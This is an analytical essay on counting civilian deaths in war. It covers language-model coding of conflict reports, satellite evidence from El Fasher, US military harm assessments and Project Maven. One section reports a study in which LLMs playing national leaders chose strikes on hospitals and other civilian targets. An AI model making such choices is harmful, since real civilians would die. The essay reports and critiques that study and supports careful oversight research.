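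Models can also miss real damage, which may be worse for oversight. When Chen and colleagues labelled the images with places that had no well-known disaster, the models' detection of real damage fell from 68.5 to 54.5 per cent. When the images had no label, the models guessed the location and reported more damage if they guessed a conflict-affected country. If the same thing happens with reports of violence, a model would be most likely to miss an attack in a district that had rarely made the news.

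### A hospital strike valued at 210 deaths

Researchers also use conflict records in tests of how models would use force. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 play the leaders of six fictional countries in an air war. Drinkall ran 90 simulations of 14 turns each. On every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from peace talks to bombing a hospital.

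LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. To measure the harm from the models' choices, Drinkall assigned a fixed number of deaths to each type of civilian or dual-use target. These numbers imitate the estimates militaries use to decide who must approve a strike. In Afghanistan in 2008, for example, an urban strike expected to kill 35 civilians reportedly required approval from as high as the US defence secretary.

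The value for each target type is the average of three events from UCDP's data for 2015 to 2024. Drinkall searched for words such as "hospital" and picked the three deadliest events that clearly fitted. For hospitals, these killed 60, 100 and 471 people:

(60 + 100 + 471) / 3 ≈ 210

The median is 100, so more than half of the value comes from one event. The paper's appendix places it in Palestine in 2015, but its UCDP number falls between those of events from 2023. It is very probably the explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza on 17 October 2023, in which Gaza officials reported at least 471 deaths.

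That toll is disputed. Al-Monitor (2023) reported that a US intelligence assessment put the number of deaths at the low end of a range from 100 to 300. Airwars also describes a "fierce dispute" about whether an Israeli strike or a misfired Palestinian rocket caused the explosion. If a rocket caused it, the event is weak evidence of the likely toll of a deliberate air strike on a hospital.

If al-Ahli's toll were 100 deaths, the hospital value would be about 87. Without the event, it would be at most 73, because the next deadliest event can't have killed more than 60. A rule requiring senior approval above 35 expected deaths would apply at any of these values. A rule with a threshold of 150 would apply to hospitals only because of the disputed toll.

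The values contain another error. The main table assigns 86 deaths to refugee camps and 64 to airports, while the appendix assigns 86 to schools and 64 to refugee camps. Drinkall warns that the values are sensitive to outliers and suitable only for comparing models. The counts of civilian strikes don't depend on these values, so the errors don't affect the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 on that measure.

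### Agreement with a database

Developers often treat a conflict database as the truth. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), for instance, uses ACLED's event counts as its measure of "actual conflict intensity". But ACLED has to choose whom to believe. Its method for Gaza keeps its death count from falling below the Health Ministry's estimate. The method also makes ACLED more likely to record Israeli claims about dead Hamas fighters than it would be if it treated all unattributed deaths as civilian. ACLED acknowledges the method's biases and considers it the best available. A model trained on the results would learn these choices as if they were facts about the war.

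In one worked example in Muki and Owolabi's prompts, police in Cameroon killed one suspected Boko Haram fighter in a village and arrested another, and the answer given is "battle". If the dead man was a civilian, the label is wrong, and a model that learns from it will tend to repeat the mistake whenever police call a victim a suspect. Some of the 62 Gemma answers counted as errors may have been correct about what happened, but nobody can tell without investigating those events again.

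Suppose ACLED's category is right for 90 of 100 events and a model agrees with ACLED on 97 of the 100. The model is then right on between 87 and 93 events, depending on whether its three disagreements correct ACLED's mistakes or add new ones.

A model trained on a conflict database also gets no examples of the killings the database omits, and giving it more news may not fill the gap. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* warns that GDELT, a large automated news index, is biased towards English and misses local-language reporting in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

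### What would justify using a model

The best argument for using models is that, without them, often nobody reads the report. A bulletin in a language that none of the coders speak adds nothing to a database. A model can read it the same night, apply the same instructions to every outlet and go through ten years of archives again if a definition changes. Human labelling is also imperfect. Muki and Owolabi cite research in which ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers by 25 percentage points on political labelling tasks.

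The case for using language models to help the people who code conflict reports is stronger than the case for replacing them. The full title of *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) includes the qualification "not good independent annotators". It would be sensible to have the model read each report separately and record who claimed what, with the sentence that supports it. An ordinary program could then line up the claims for an analyst, so the model would not have to choose between, for example, an army's claim that 12 militants died and a hospital's claim that 30 civilians did.

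Operators should test such a system before relying on it, using raw reports of events that investigators later established by other means, such as exhumations. They should also translate the same report into both sides' languages, remove place names and add loaded phrases, and check that the extracted facts stay the same. They should measure error rates separately for each armed actor and each country. In Nigeria, Llama was about 89 per cent accurate on the 84 per cent of events where its confidence was high. In Cameroon, Muki and Owolabi found that people would have to review about 47 per cent of cases to keep a general model's accuracy on the rest above 80 per cent.

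People also need to check a random sample of the reports the model dismissed, because reviewing only its alerts would never reveal a miss. Suppose it dismisses 20,000 reports in a month, and auditors read 300 of them and find no mistakes. By a standard statistical rule, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1 per cent, which is 200 missed reports of attacks on civilians. To lower that limit to 20, the auditors would have to read about 3,000 reports without finding a mistake.

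## Satellite monitoring of the war in Sudan

Software that reads reports of violence depends on people to file them, and few people in much of Sudan can. The country's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. When the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in the western region of Darfur, in October 2025, communications were down and aid workers could not get in. Satellites could still observe the city, so it is a good test of how much a monitor can learn with almost nobody on the ground.

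### Finding fires by compressing images

Burning is one of the easier kinds of attack to see from above because it leaves a dark scar. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart, 2025) presents a detector for images from PlanetScope, a commercial satellite fleet that photographs most places almost daily. Each pixel covers about 3 metres of ground.

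The software cuts an image into tiles of 32 by 32 pixels, about 96 metres on a side. Each pixel has four values (red, green, blue and near-infrared), so a tile consists of 4,096 numbers. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses each tile to a code of 128 numbers, then rebuilds the tile from that code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the network learns to keep broad patterns and drop noise. Training also pushes the codes towards a common bell-shaped distribution, which tends to give similar tiles similar codes.

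To look for a fire, the software compresses a tile from before the attack and one from after it, and compares the two codes, *a* and *b*:

change = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two codes, treated as vectors. Identical codes give a change score of 0, and larger values suggest that something has happened on the ground. The network needs no labelled examples of fires, which are scarce in a war. It was trained on 233 scenes of floods and other disasters, none of them from Sudan. But the score measures change of any kind, so a bulldozed market could also raise it.

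Atwal and colleagues tested the detector on five places attacked in April and May 2024: a market in Omdurman, part of El Fasher and three nearby villages. They compared it with three older methods. One applies the detector's cosine formula to the raw pixels, another (CVA) measures shifts in colour values, and the third (IR-MAD) identifies statistically unusual changes.

| Place | Share of fire tiles found | Share of flagged tiles with fire | Overall score, new method | Overall score, best older method |
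|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdurman market | 75% | 68% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| El Fasher | 66% | 62% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Muqrin | 82% | 79% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Jaranga | 64% | 60% | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Sarafaya | 83% | 80% | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The overall score combines results at every possible threshold, and a perfect score is 1. Random guessing would score below 0.10, because fire had affected less than a tenth of each scene. The new method had the highest score in every scene, but it missed about a third of the fire tiles in El Fasher. Old burns and charred-looking debris caused most of its false alarms, and most of the fires it missed were smaller than a pixel.

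### What counted as a real fire

At least three analysts outlined the reference fire areas for each scene using images from the same satellites. They agreed more than 90 per cent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. To avoid testing the detector only on fires known from images, the team chose incidents that other sources had reported and checked them against data from NASA's heat-sensing satellites.

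The cross-check is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because both of the "independent reports" that the paper cites for it come from Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab, which works largely from satellite images. A fire that left no mark visible from space would probably be missing from both the reports and the detector's output, so the cross-check would not count it as a miss.

The five incidents were also favourable cases. Each had a cloud-free image within 24 hours of the reported attack, and every scene contained a fire, so the test does not show how often the detector would raise an alarm on a day without fires. A rough calculation suggests that it could do so often. The El Fasher scene has about 590 tiles. If 50 of them had fire, the detector found 33 and wrongly flagged about 20 others, or 3.7 per cent of the tiles without fire. During the siege, an earthen wall enclosed the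 city and its surroundings, an area of about 700 square kilometres, or 76,000 tiles. At the same rate, each daily scan of that area would produce about 2,800 false alarms. The true number might be much lower away from recent burns, but nobody has measured it.

Atwal and colleagues intend the detector to verify incidents already reported. That would avoid most of the false alarms, but the detector would then depend on reports, which are scarce in Sudan.

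The monitoring system delivers a result 24 to 30 hours after the satellite takes the picture. The image takes 18 to 20 of those hours to arrive, so a faster neural network would hardly shorten the delay.

### What analysts saw in El Fasher

A human body is smaller than a PlanetScope pixel, so the Yale lab's analysts looked for killings in much sharper commercial images, which they examined by eye.

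The RSF claimed full control of El Fasher on 26 October 2025, after a siege of about 18 months. The lab published its first report the next day, using images taken that day, according to Sudan Tribune's *Yale report points to ethnic cleansing, war crimes in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025). On 28 October it published images of the maternity hospital that showed new piles of white objects, 1.1 to 1.9 metres long, near reddish patches of ground. A day later, the World Health Organization announced that more than 460 patients and staff had died in a massacre there, according to JusticeInfo's *In Sudan, satellite images uncover atrocities in El-Fasher*.

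A white object of the right length could be a body, a sack or a rolled mat, so the analysts looked for several signs together. The object had to be absent from earlier images. Nearby ground that turned red and later brown was consistent with drying blood. The analysts also compared the images with videos that RSF fighters had posted of themselves killing people.

By December the lab had identified 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains, all of which had appeared by 1 November. It monitored them until 28 November, during which time 108 changed size, including 57 that vanished, according to Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF conducting campaign to cover up mass atrocities in el-Fasher*. Radio Dabanga's *Yale lab ‘confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher’* explains that the lab used such changes to tell bodies from debris, because people do not normally burn, bury or remove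 debris. This reasoning applies to the clusters that changed, while the identification of the other 42 rests on their size, timing and surroundings.

Satellite images show that a cemetery in Daraja Oula, the last neighbourhood where many civilians had sheltered, gained about 90 burial mounds in the weeks before the city fell and none in the month after. Together with the clusters, the lack of new mounds suggests that nobody was left who could safely bury the dead. Without the clusters, it could also mean that people had stopped dying.

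Later interviews support the lab's main finding. The UN human rights office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days, at least 4,400 in the city and over 1,600 on the routes out, according to The New Arab's *War crimes committed in Sudan's El-Fasher*. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in February 2026 that the killings bore the hallmarks of genocide. Neither UN finding establishes what was in any particular cluster.

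### From clusters to a death toll

| Source | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | More than 460 | The maternity hospital |
| UN human rights office | More than 6,000 | First three days of the offensive |
| Yale lab | 60,000 | Killings after the city fell |
| UCDP | 60,000; high estimate 75,000 | El Fasher |
| ACLED | About 19,000 | All political violence in Sudan in 2025 |

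The UN office warned that the full toll was "undoubtedly significantly higher" than its figure (UN News, 2026). According to The New Arab, the office interviewed just over 140 people. That is more than 40 killings for each interview, so much of the count probably rests on witnesses' estimates of how many died in a group.

The figure of 60,000 is harder to assess. In its December report, quoted in JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025), the lab judged that the number of bodies was "likely in the tens of thousands" but added that its evidence "cannot be used to estimate the number of people who have died". A toll of 60,000 would mean an average of 400 bodies in each of the 150 clusters, but the lab's analysts measured the piles without counting the bodies in them.

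Nathaniel Raymond, the lab's director, explained the figure more fully to British MPs in June 2026. In *Written Testimony* (2026), he said it combines the clusters with human sources on the ground, UN figures and the work of Sudanese journalists. He wrote that "at least as many as 60,000 people may have been murdered", which leaves unclear whether the number is a minimum or a maximum, though others have repeated it as a minimum.

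UCDP's matching figure draws directly on the Yale lab, so it is not independent confirmation. UCDP also gives a much lower "low" estimate to reflect the uncertainty. ACLED's national total is smaller than UCDP's figure for one city because ACLED takes the most conservative number when sources disagree and counts only deaths linked to a specific incident, while UCDP can enter a broad total as a single "summary" event. Vesco and colleagues, who surveyed UCDP's coders, explain these differences in allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026).

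Suppose a government had promised to stop arms sales to any country backing a side in Sudan once deaths in a year passed 50,000. The promise would have taken effect for 2025 based on UCDP's data, but ACLED's count was far below that threshold.

### Deaths in Khartoum that no list held

Images are even less useful for counting deaths from hunger and disease. *War-time mortality in Sudan* (Dahab, AbuKoura and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, tried to include these deaths. It compiled three lists of the dead: one from a public online survey, one from a survey passed through private networks, and one from about 150 social media pages with obituaries. It then applied capture–recapture, the method researchers used on Gaza's lists, to Khartoum State, the only state with enough names.

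They estimated 61,202 deaths from all causes between 15 April 2023 and 4 June 2024, with a 95 per cent interval of 22,286 to 209,151. An estimated 26,024 of these deaths were violent (12,571 to 58,704). About 95 per cent of all deaths and 93 per cent of violent deaths were on none of the three lists. If the true number of deaths from all causes were at the bottom of the interval, about 86 per cent would still be missing from the lists.

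The interval is so wide partly because the lists, unlike Gaza's, had no ID numbers. Many records were incomplete, and a few names, such as Mohamed and Ahmed, are very common, so it was often unclear whether two records described the same man. The estimate for all deaths ranged, at the extremes, from 21,000 to 211,000 depending on how strictly records had to match. Under the more plausible matching rules, that total was fairly stable, but the estimate for violent deaths ranged from about 7,000 to 26,000.

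The published figure for violent deaths is therefore at the top of the plausible range. The study's best-known comparison is that violence killed more people in the capital's state than the 20,178 ACLED had recorded in the whole country. That is probably true, given how much ACLED's method leaves out, but it would not hold at the lower settings. The figure could also be too low, because the lists contain implausibly few children and leave out missing people who may have died.

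Atwal and colleagues' paper on fires gives 61,000 as the number of "war-related deaths" from attacks on civilians across Sudan. This looks like the estimate for Khartoum alone, and more than half of the deaths in that estimate were not violent.

A death missing from all of these lists may still have left evidence. Sudan's forensic authority reported in December 2025 that it had overseen the collection and reburial of 15,000 bodies in Khartoum State, according to Middle East Eye. No similar effort is possible in El Fasher while the RSF controls the city, and Raymond expects that months of burning and burial will make a full count impossible.

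### Who died, and who killed them

Satellite images can date an event only to the interval between two pictures. For the three villages in the fire study, the "before" image was taken six weeks before the later one. Smoke in the later image showed that some fires were still burning that day, but a burn scar without smoke could date from any time in those six weeks.

A shape 1.7 metres long in a satellite image does not show whether the dead person was a nurse or a soldier. At El Fasher, the analysts inferred civilian deaths from the setting, such as a hospital or a neighbourhood full of displaced families. A resident told Middle East Eye that fighters in Daraja Oula separated the men from their families and immediately killed anyone they decided was a soldier. Killing a soldier who has surrendered is also a war crime, but a satellite cannot show whether he had surrendered. A monitor that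 counts only civilians would need witnesses to classify these deaths.

Responsibility was easier to infer in El Fasher than it usually is. The RSF held the city, vehicles of the kind it uses stood near at least 31 of the clusters, and its fighters filmed themselves. Air attacks are harder to attribute. A hole in a roof once suggested an army attack, because the army had the aircraft, but the RSF now flies drones as well.

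### Warnings that came in time

Raymond says the lab warned members of the UN Security Council in July 2023 that the RSF would probably attack El Fasher and kill people from the Fur and Zaghawa ethnic groups. He recommended sending a UN brigade from South Sudan before the dry season made the roads passable. The lab later gave up US State Department funding so that it could issue warnings independently, published nearly 70 reports during the siege and briefed British officials more than two dozen times. The RSF still took the city, and a year later satellite images showed almost no civilian life there, according to Radio Dabanga's *Yale report reveals El Fasher’s devastation a year after RSF takeover* (2026).

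Raymond's testimony is one side's record of those meetings, based on the lab's own notes and messages. It also shows that in November 2023 the lab judged an assault on the city to be imminent. The lab was right about the danger and the likely victims, but heavy fighting in the city began only in May 2024, and the city held out until October 2025, so an official could have taken the warning for a false alarm.

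The evidence was much clearer by the spring of 2024. The lab reported arson in nine villages on 16 April. Its later study found that the RSF had razed at least 41 farming communities around El Fasher between 31 March and 12 June, according to Radio Dabanga's *Yale HRL*. Fire activity was more than four times its average for the previous five years, and farmland near the burnt villages shrank by 82 per cent. Governments had more than a year to respond before El Fasher fell.

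Publication apparently changed some of the RSF's conduct. After the outcry over the first images, its leader announced an inquiry, and its fighters posted far fewer videos, almost none with data showing when and where they were filmed. This made later killings harder to trace. In early November the RSF also closed a gap that people had used to escape through the earthen wall, and had probably begun burning bodies, according to Middle East Eye. It might have done both without any publicity. There is no sign that the reports stopped the killing.

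Publishing images can also endanger the people in them. In November 2026 the lab confirmed that the army had bombarded El Nahud, a town in West Kordofan where many civilians remained, but withheld the locations and images to protect those civilians, according to allAfrica's *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the lab's findings against images it withholds.

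One failure does not prove that warnings are useless, because few people will ever hear about an attack that a commander called off for fear of being seen by satellite. El Fasher does show that good evidence, delivered early and repeatedly, is not enough to prevent a massacre. In Radio Dabanga's *2026 will be the bloodiest year of the Sudan war* (2026), Raymond blames the failure on the United States, Britain and the European Union, which in his view valued their ties with the United Arab Emirates more than Sudanese lives. The Emirates deny backing the RSF.

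A better detector would not have fixed this, but a rule agreed in advance might have helped, such as one suspending arms sales to the RSF's suspected backers once satellites confirmed ten burnt villages. The burning in 2024 would have met that threshold four times over. But some government would have had to adopt the rule and keep to it, and the governments that Raymond briefed had shown little wish to be bound by satellite evidence.

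## How the US military assesses civilian harm

Unlike the satellite analysts at El Fasher, a military that investigates its own strikes knows where and when it fired, what it was aiming at and often what the target looked like on video beforehand. But it also has an interest in finding that it killed no civilians. The United States is one of very few countries whose armed forces publish an annual count of the civilians they have killed. Airwars, a persistent critic of the numbers, still calls the annual report "a positive example of state practice" in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

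### From a report to a finding

The count rests on civilian harm assessments, the military's own inquiries into whether an operation killed or injured civilians. The steps are set out in the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

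Suppose a charity reports that an American air strike killed a family of four in a farmhouse. The report goes to a civilian harm assessment cell, a team at the regional command. The cell needs the date, time and exact location, some indication that the strike hurt people or damaged property, and some indication that US forces may have been responsible. If any of this is missing, the cell should ask the charity for it where practicable.

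The cell then compares the reported time and place with records of US operations. If no strike matches, it can recommend closing the case. Whether it finds a match depends heavily on how far from the farmhouse it searches. The department asks for "appropriately sized" windows of time and distance but doesn't specify a size. Weidmann found that news reports from Afghanistan often gave locations more than 15 kilometres off, so a search within one kilometre could easily miss the right strike.

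If a strike does fit, a unit that took no part in it carries out the assessment. Its members look at planning documents, surveillance video, intelligence, news reports and whatever the charity can supply. They may also interview witnesses but are not required to. The commander approves the result, sends it back or orders a fuller investigation. New information can reopen the case.

Assessors must decide whether an operation "more likely than not" killed or injured civilians. They leave out people who lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. The annual report also leaves out deaths from weapons that an ally operated.

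The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that the Joint Staff's guidance lacked the minimum standards that a 2022 reform plan had called for, such as a list of questions every assessment should answer. Two assessment cells could therefore reach different conclusions about civilian harm at the same farmhouse.

### When evidence is missing

"More likely than not" normally means a probability above one half. The department's own explanation sets a slightly lower bar. The standard is met if there is reason to believe that US forces harmed civilians and the other available information gives no greater reason to believe that they didn't. Under a literal reading, evenly balanced evidence meets the standard, and so does a credible report from the charity if no evidence contradicts it.

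But many reports are never assessed against the standard. A case can end earlier if the charity doesn't know which night the strike happened, or if the military's log has the wrong coordinates. The department acknowledges that it has been unable to assess some reports because they contained too little information. If the neighbours have fled and nobody reports the strike, there may be no case at all. None of these outcomes adds to the published total, so the total is the same as if investigators had gone to the farmhouse and found everyone alive.

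Video is harder to interpret than it seems. Suppose the charity's report makes it 60 per cent likely that a family was inside, and a drone camera would have spotted such a family half the time. If the footage shows nobody, the probability falls to

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 43 per cent

and the finding changes to "no harm". If the family had stayed indoors the whole time, though, the camera had almost no chance of seeing them, and the probability should stay near 60 per cent. The empty footage is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, somebody has to find out how the family spent the evening, which usually means talking to a neighbour.

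Officials have rarely interviewed local people about US strikes. The Intercept (2019) quotes Brian Castner of Amnesty International as saying that none of the 150 people Amnesty interviewed about US strikes in Somalia had ever spoken to a Somali or American official about them. Africa Command, which runs US operations there, rejected Amnesty's findings because of "contradictory intelligence that cannot be disclosed", according to the Mail & Guardian. Nobody outside the command can check whether that intelligence was strong or was only video of a roof with no visible activity.

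Adding up yes-or-no findings can also undercount the strikes that killed civilians. If ten strikes each have a 40 per cent chance of having killed a civilian, about four of them probably did, but the official count for all ten is zero.

### The findings for 2025

The department accepts that US operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025. All were in Yemen, where US forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes against the Houthi movement in seven weeks that spring. The table compares the three accepted incidents with Airwars' count.

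| Incident | Killed, official | Injured, official | Killed, Airwars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 25 | 3 to 4 at first; its incident listing now shows 5 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 171 | At least 84 |
| Saada, 28 April | 68 in the table, 47 in the text | 47 in the table, 68 in the text | Cites the official toll as 68 |
| Whole campaign | 153 | 243 | At least 224, in at least 30 incidents |

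The department's table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured in the strike on a detention centre in Saada, but the paragraph below it swaps the two figures. The table puts the injured before the killed, so the writer probably misread the column order. The published total of 153 killed agrees with the table. A program that took its figures from the paragraphs would get 132 killed and 264 injured.

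The assessors interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites for any of the three incidents, because the area was contested. Using intelligence, imagery and public reporting, they still accepted one of the highest tolls from a single strike that the US military has ever acknowledged, so the military does not always need a site visit to find that a strike harmed civilians. The close match with Airwars's figures is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two sets were independent. Airwars had referred all three incidents to the military, and both used public reports from Yemen, so both sets of figures probably rest partly on the same local claims.

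Most of the disagreement is about smaller incidents. If Airwars' figure for Saada is near the official 68, its other 27 or more incidents account for about 70 deaths. The department says it was still assessing 15 further incidents on 1 February 2026. Even if all 15 are on Airwars' list, at least a dozen of Airwars' incidents were neither accepted nor still being assessed, and the annual report does not explain what happened to them. The disagreement arose after outside sources had reported the incidents, so it is separate from the tendency of conflict databases to capture large events better than small ones.

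The report became public in August 2026, about 16 months after the strikes. A restraint mechanism that relied on it would have had no information to act on during the campaign. For more than a year, the mechanism would also have shown zero harm for each of the 15 open incidents, unless its designers had made "open" a separate category.

Elsewhere, the department found no civilian casualties from its 2025 operations, including the June strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, though three reports about Somalia remained open. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) points out that the count also excludes everyone killed in US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The department says that campaign targets "narco-terrorists", while critics regard the dead as civilians. The two sides disagree about what makes someone a civilian, so better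 evidence about who died would not settle the dispute.

#### Two findings from 2018

The report also lists nine deaths from 2018 that are not included in the 153. Eight people died and 14 were injured in a ground operation with air support at Al Baghdadi in Iraq. The evidence in that case did include site visits and witness interviews.

The ninth was a teenage boy who died in an air strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018. Africa Command had already acknowledged that the strike killed a woman and a child. The first inquiry, which The Intercept (2023) published, found that the task force had mistaken the woman and child for one man, and that everyone had followed standard procedures. Years later, after civil society groups sent in new information, assessors used new methods to re-examine video that the military had held since the strike, interviewed more people and found that the boy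 had also been killed.

### A ground survey in Iraq

A proper test of the official rate would require picking a set of strikes without knowing which had killed civilians, then visiting every site. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) came close to this for the air war against Islamic State. The 18-month investigation for the New York Times covered, by Khan's account to PBS, every air strike the two could identify in three areas near Mosul that the group had held: the centre of Qaiyara, the town of Shura and the Aden district of East Mosul.

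*The human tragedies of 'precision' bombings* (Transform Defence, 2018) includes an extract about a survey of 103 strikes. The surveyors gave the coordinates and date ranges to analysts at the US-led coalition's air base in Qatar. They then calculated the share of strikes that had killed civilians, counting only those within a set distance of a strike in the coalition's records. At 600 metres, 65 strikes counted, and 15 of them had killed at least 54 civilians in total. At every distance they tried, about one strike in five had killed civilians. This was 31 times the coalition's own rate at the time, which was one in 157, based on 89 strikes that had killed civilians out of more than 14,000.

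Chance can't explain a difference of that size. If the 65 strikes were a random sample, the true rate would very probably be between 14 and 35 per cent, and the official rate was 0.6 per cent. But the survey covered built-up places in three districts near Mosul, where civilians lived close to Islamic State fighters, while the 14,000 strikes also included attacks on vehicles and positions in open country. The survey's rate of one in five therefore can't be assumed to hold for the whole air war.

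This objection lowers the estimate, but not enough to support the official figure. If only a third of all strikes were like the ones surveyed and the rest killed no civilians, about 7 per cent of strikes would have killed civilians, still ten times the official rate. For the official count of 89 such strikes to be right, strikes like the ones surveyed would have to be about 3 per cent of the total (445 of 14,000), and the other 97 per cent would have to have killed no civilians.

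Other objections are harder to quantify. Iraqi aircraft and artillery were also attacking the area, so the 600-metre limit could have attributed some of their strikes to the coalition, though the rate was similar at the other limits. Relatives may have hidden that some of the dead were fighters, but families with no survivors had nobody to report their deaths. The coalition had not responded publicly three weeks after publication, according to Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017). The department's general reply to such work, repeated in its report for 2025, is that outside groups lack its planning data and intelligence, and that interviews and media reports alone can be incomplete or wrong.

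Evidence that the coalition used its extra information poorly weakens that reply. Human Rights Watch (2017) noted that the reporters had found a consistent failure to investigate claims properly or keep the records needed to do so. It also cited Marc Garlasco, a former UN investigator, who said that the small US team rarely spoke to people on the ground. Reporters at The New York Times later obtained the military's own assessment files and found that officials had dismissed many allegations after barely evaluating them. By then the official count of civilian deaths from air strikes in Iraq and Syria was 1,417. The Times reporters followed up a sample of cases from those wars and Afghanistan and found hundreds of uncounted deaths.

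### Somalia before and after Project Maven

If official assessments miss many deaths, researchers can't use them to tell whether AI has made targeting safer, and have to use outside counts instead. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, did this for Somalia. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that trained software to recognise people and vehicles in drone video, reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017. The figures below, from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), compare the two years on either side of that date. The last row is calculated from the first two.

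| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but the numbers are small enough that this increase could easily be due to chance.

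Maven may have caused some of the extra strikes, since it was meant to find more targets faster, but the rules had changed first. The Intercept (2020) reports that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This removed an Obama-era requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Shabibi names these changes and greater use of private contractors as other factors behind the rise.

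The timing makes the two explanations very hard to separate. The looser rules applied throughout the period after Maven arrived, while the strict rules applied for most of the period before. Amnesty counted at least 35 strikes in 2017, nearly all of them before Maven arrived, and at least 47 in 2018, so the campaign was already growing. A fairer comparison would begin in April 2017 and compare the months under the new rules before and after Maven arrived. But the period before Maven would then last only about eight months, with too few strikes for a firm answer.

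The counts have weaknesses too. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019, so the people doing the counting changed during the "after" period. The same page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The Maven analysis has 104 in four years, so it probably includes allegations with weaker evidence that the United States was responsible.

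Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven, because that information is classified. The article's subtitle accurately reports "no evidence that it reduced harm", but the data contain no good evidence that Maven increased harm either. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, early Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain. That figure may not apply to Somalia, since the first models were trained on thousands of hours of Somali footage. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

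A strike can be unlawful or unwise even when software correctly detects the target. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. A person made the separate judgement of whether it was a threat, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review.

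#### No record of whether AI was used

The US military may be unable to tell whether AI helped to identify the target of a strike that killed a civilian. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said at the time that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car when a strike hit it. A Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described.

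Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets. The military would fill much of this gap if it added one entry to each strike file recording whether software proposed or identified the target and what an analyst then checked. Researchers could then compare strikes with and without AI in the same country under the same rules, but they would have to account for the possibility that officers use the software for different kinds of target.

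The public record on Somalia is getting worse. Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes there in 2026 by 3 December, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and harm assessments with its strike announcements in 2025, according to DeCamp (2026) in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia as Trump Continues Record-Breaking Bombing*.

### The cuts of 2025

The 2022 reform plan was meant to fix many of the problems the Iraq survey had exposed. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a deadline of September 2025. It included the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that trains commands, advises their assessment cells and collects lessons from past strikes. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) puts the centre's staff at about 40 in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. The report describes this as a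 reduction of about two-thirds, but its figures give a reduction closer to four-fifths. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has acknowledged that the command's own civilian-harm team went from ten people to one.

Some of the work that stopped had barely begun. At a workshop in November 2024, Central Command presented a case study of its first interview under the new system with a person harmed in a US operation. During the 2025 Yemen campaign, the centre advised Central Command's assessment cell on which local groups were reliable sources. It also planned to send the cell extra people, but the campaign ended before they were sent.

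The Army also stopped funding a shared database of civilian harm, which was meant to give every command the same format for recording incidents. The inspector general's summary describes the database as on track for first use in October 2025, but according to an appendix to the same report, users who tested the platform found it unusable. The cut therefore ended an unfinished project rather than a working database. Still, without a common format, an automated oversight program would have to piece together records that each command keeps in its own way.

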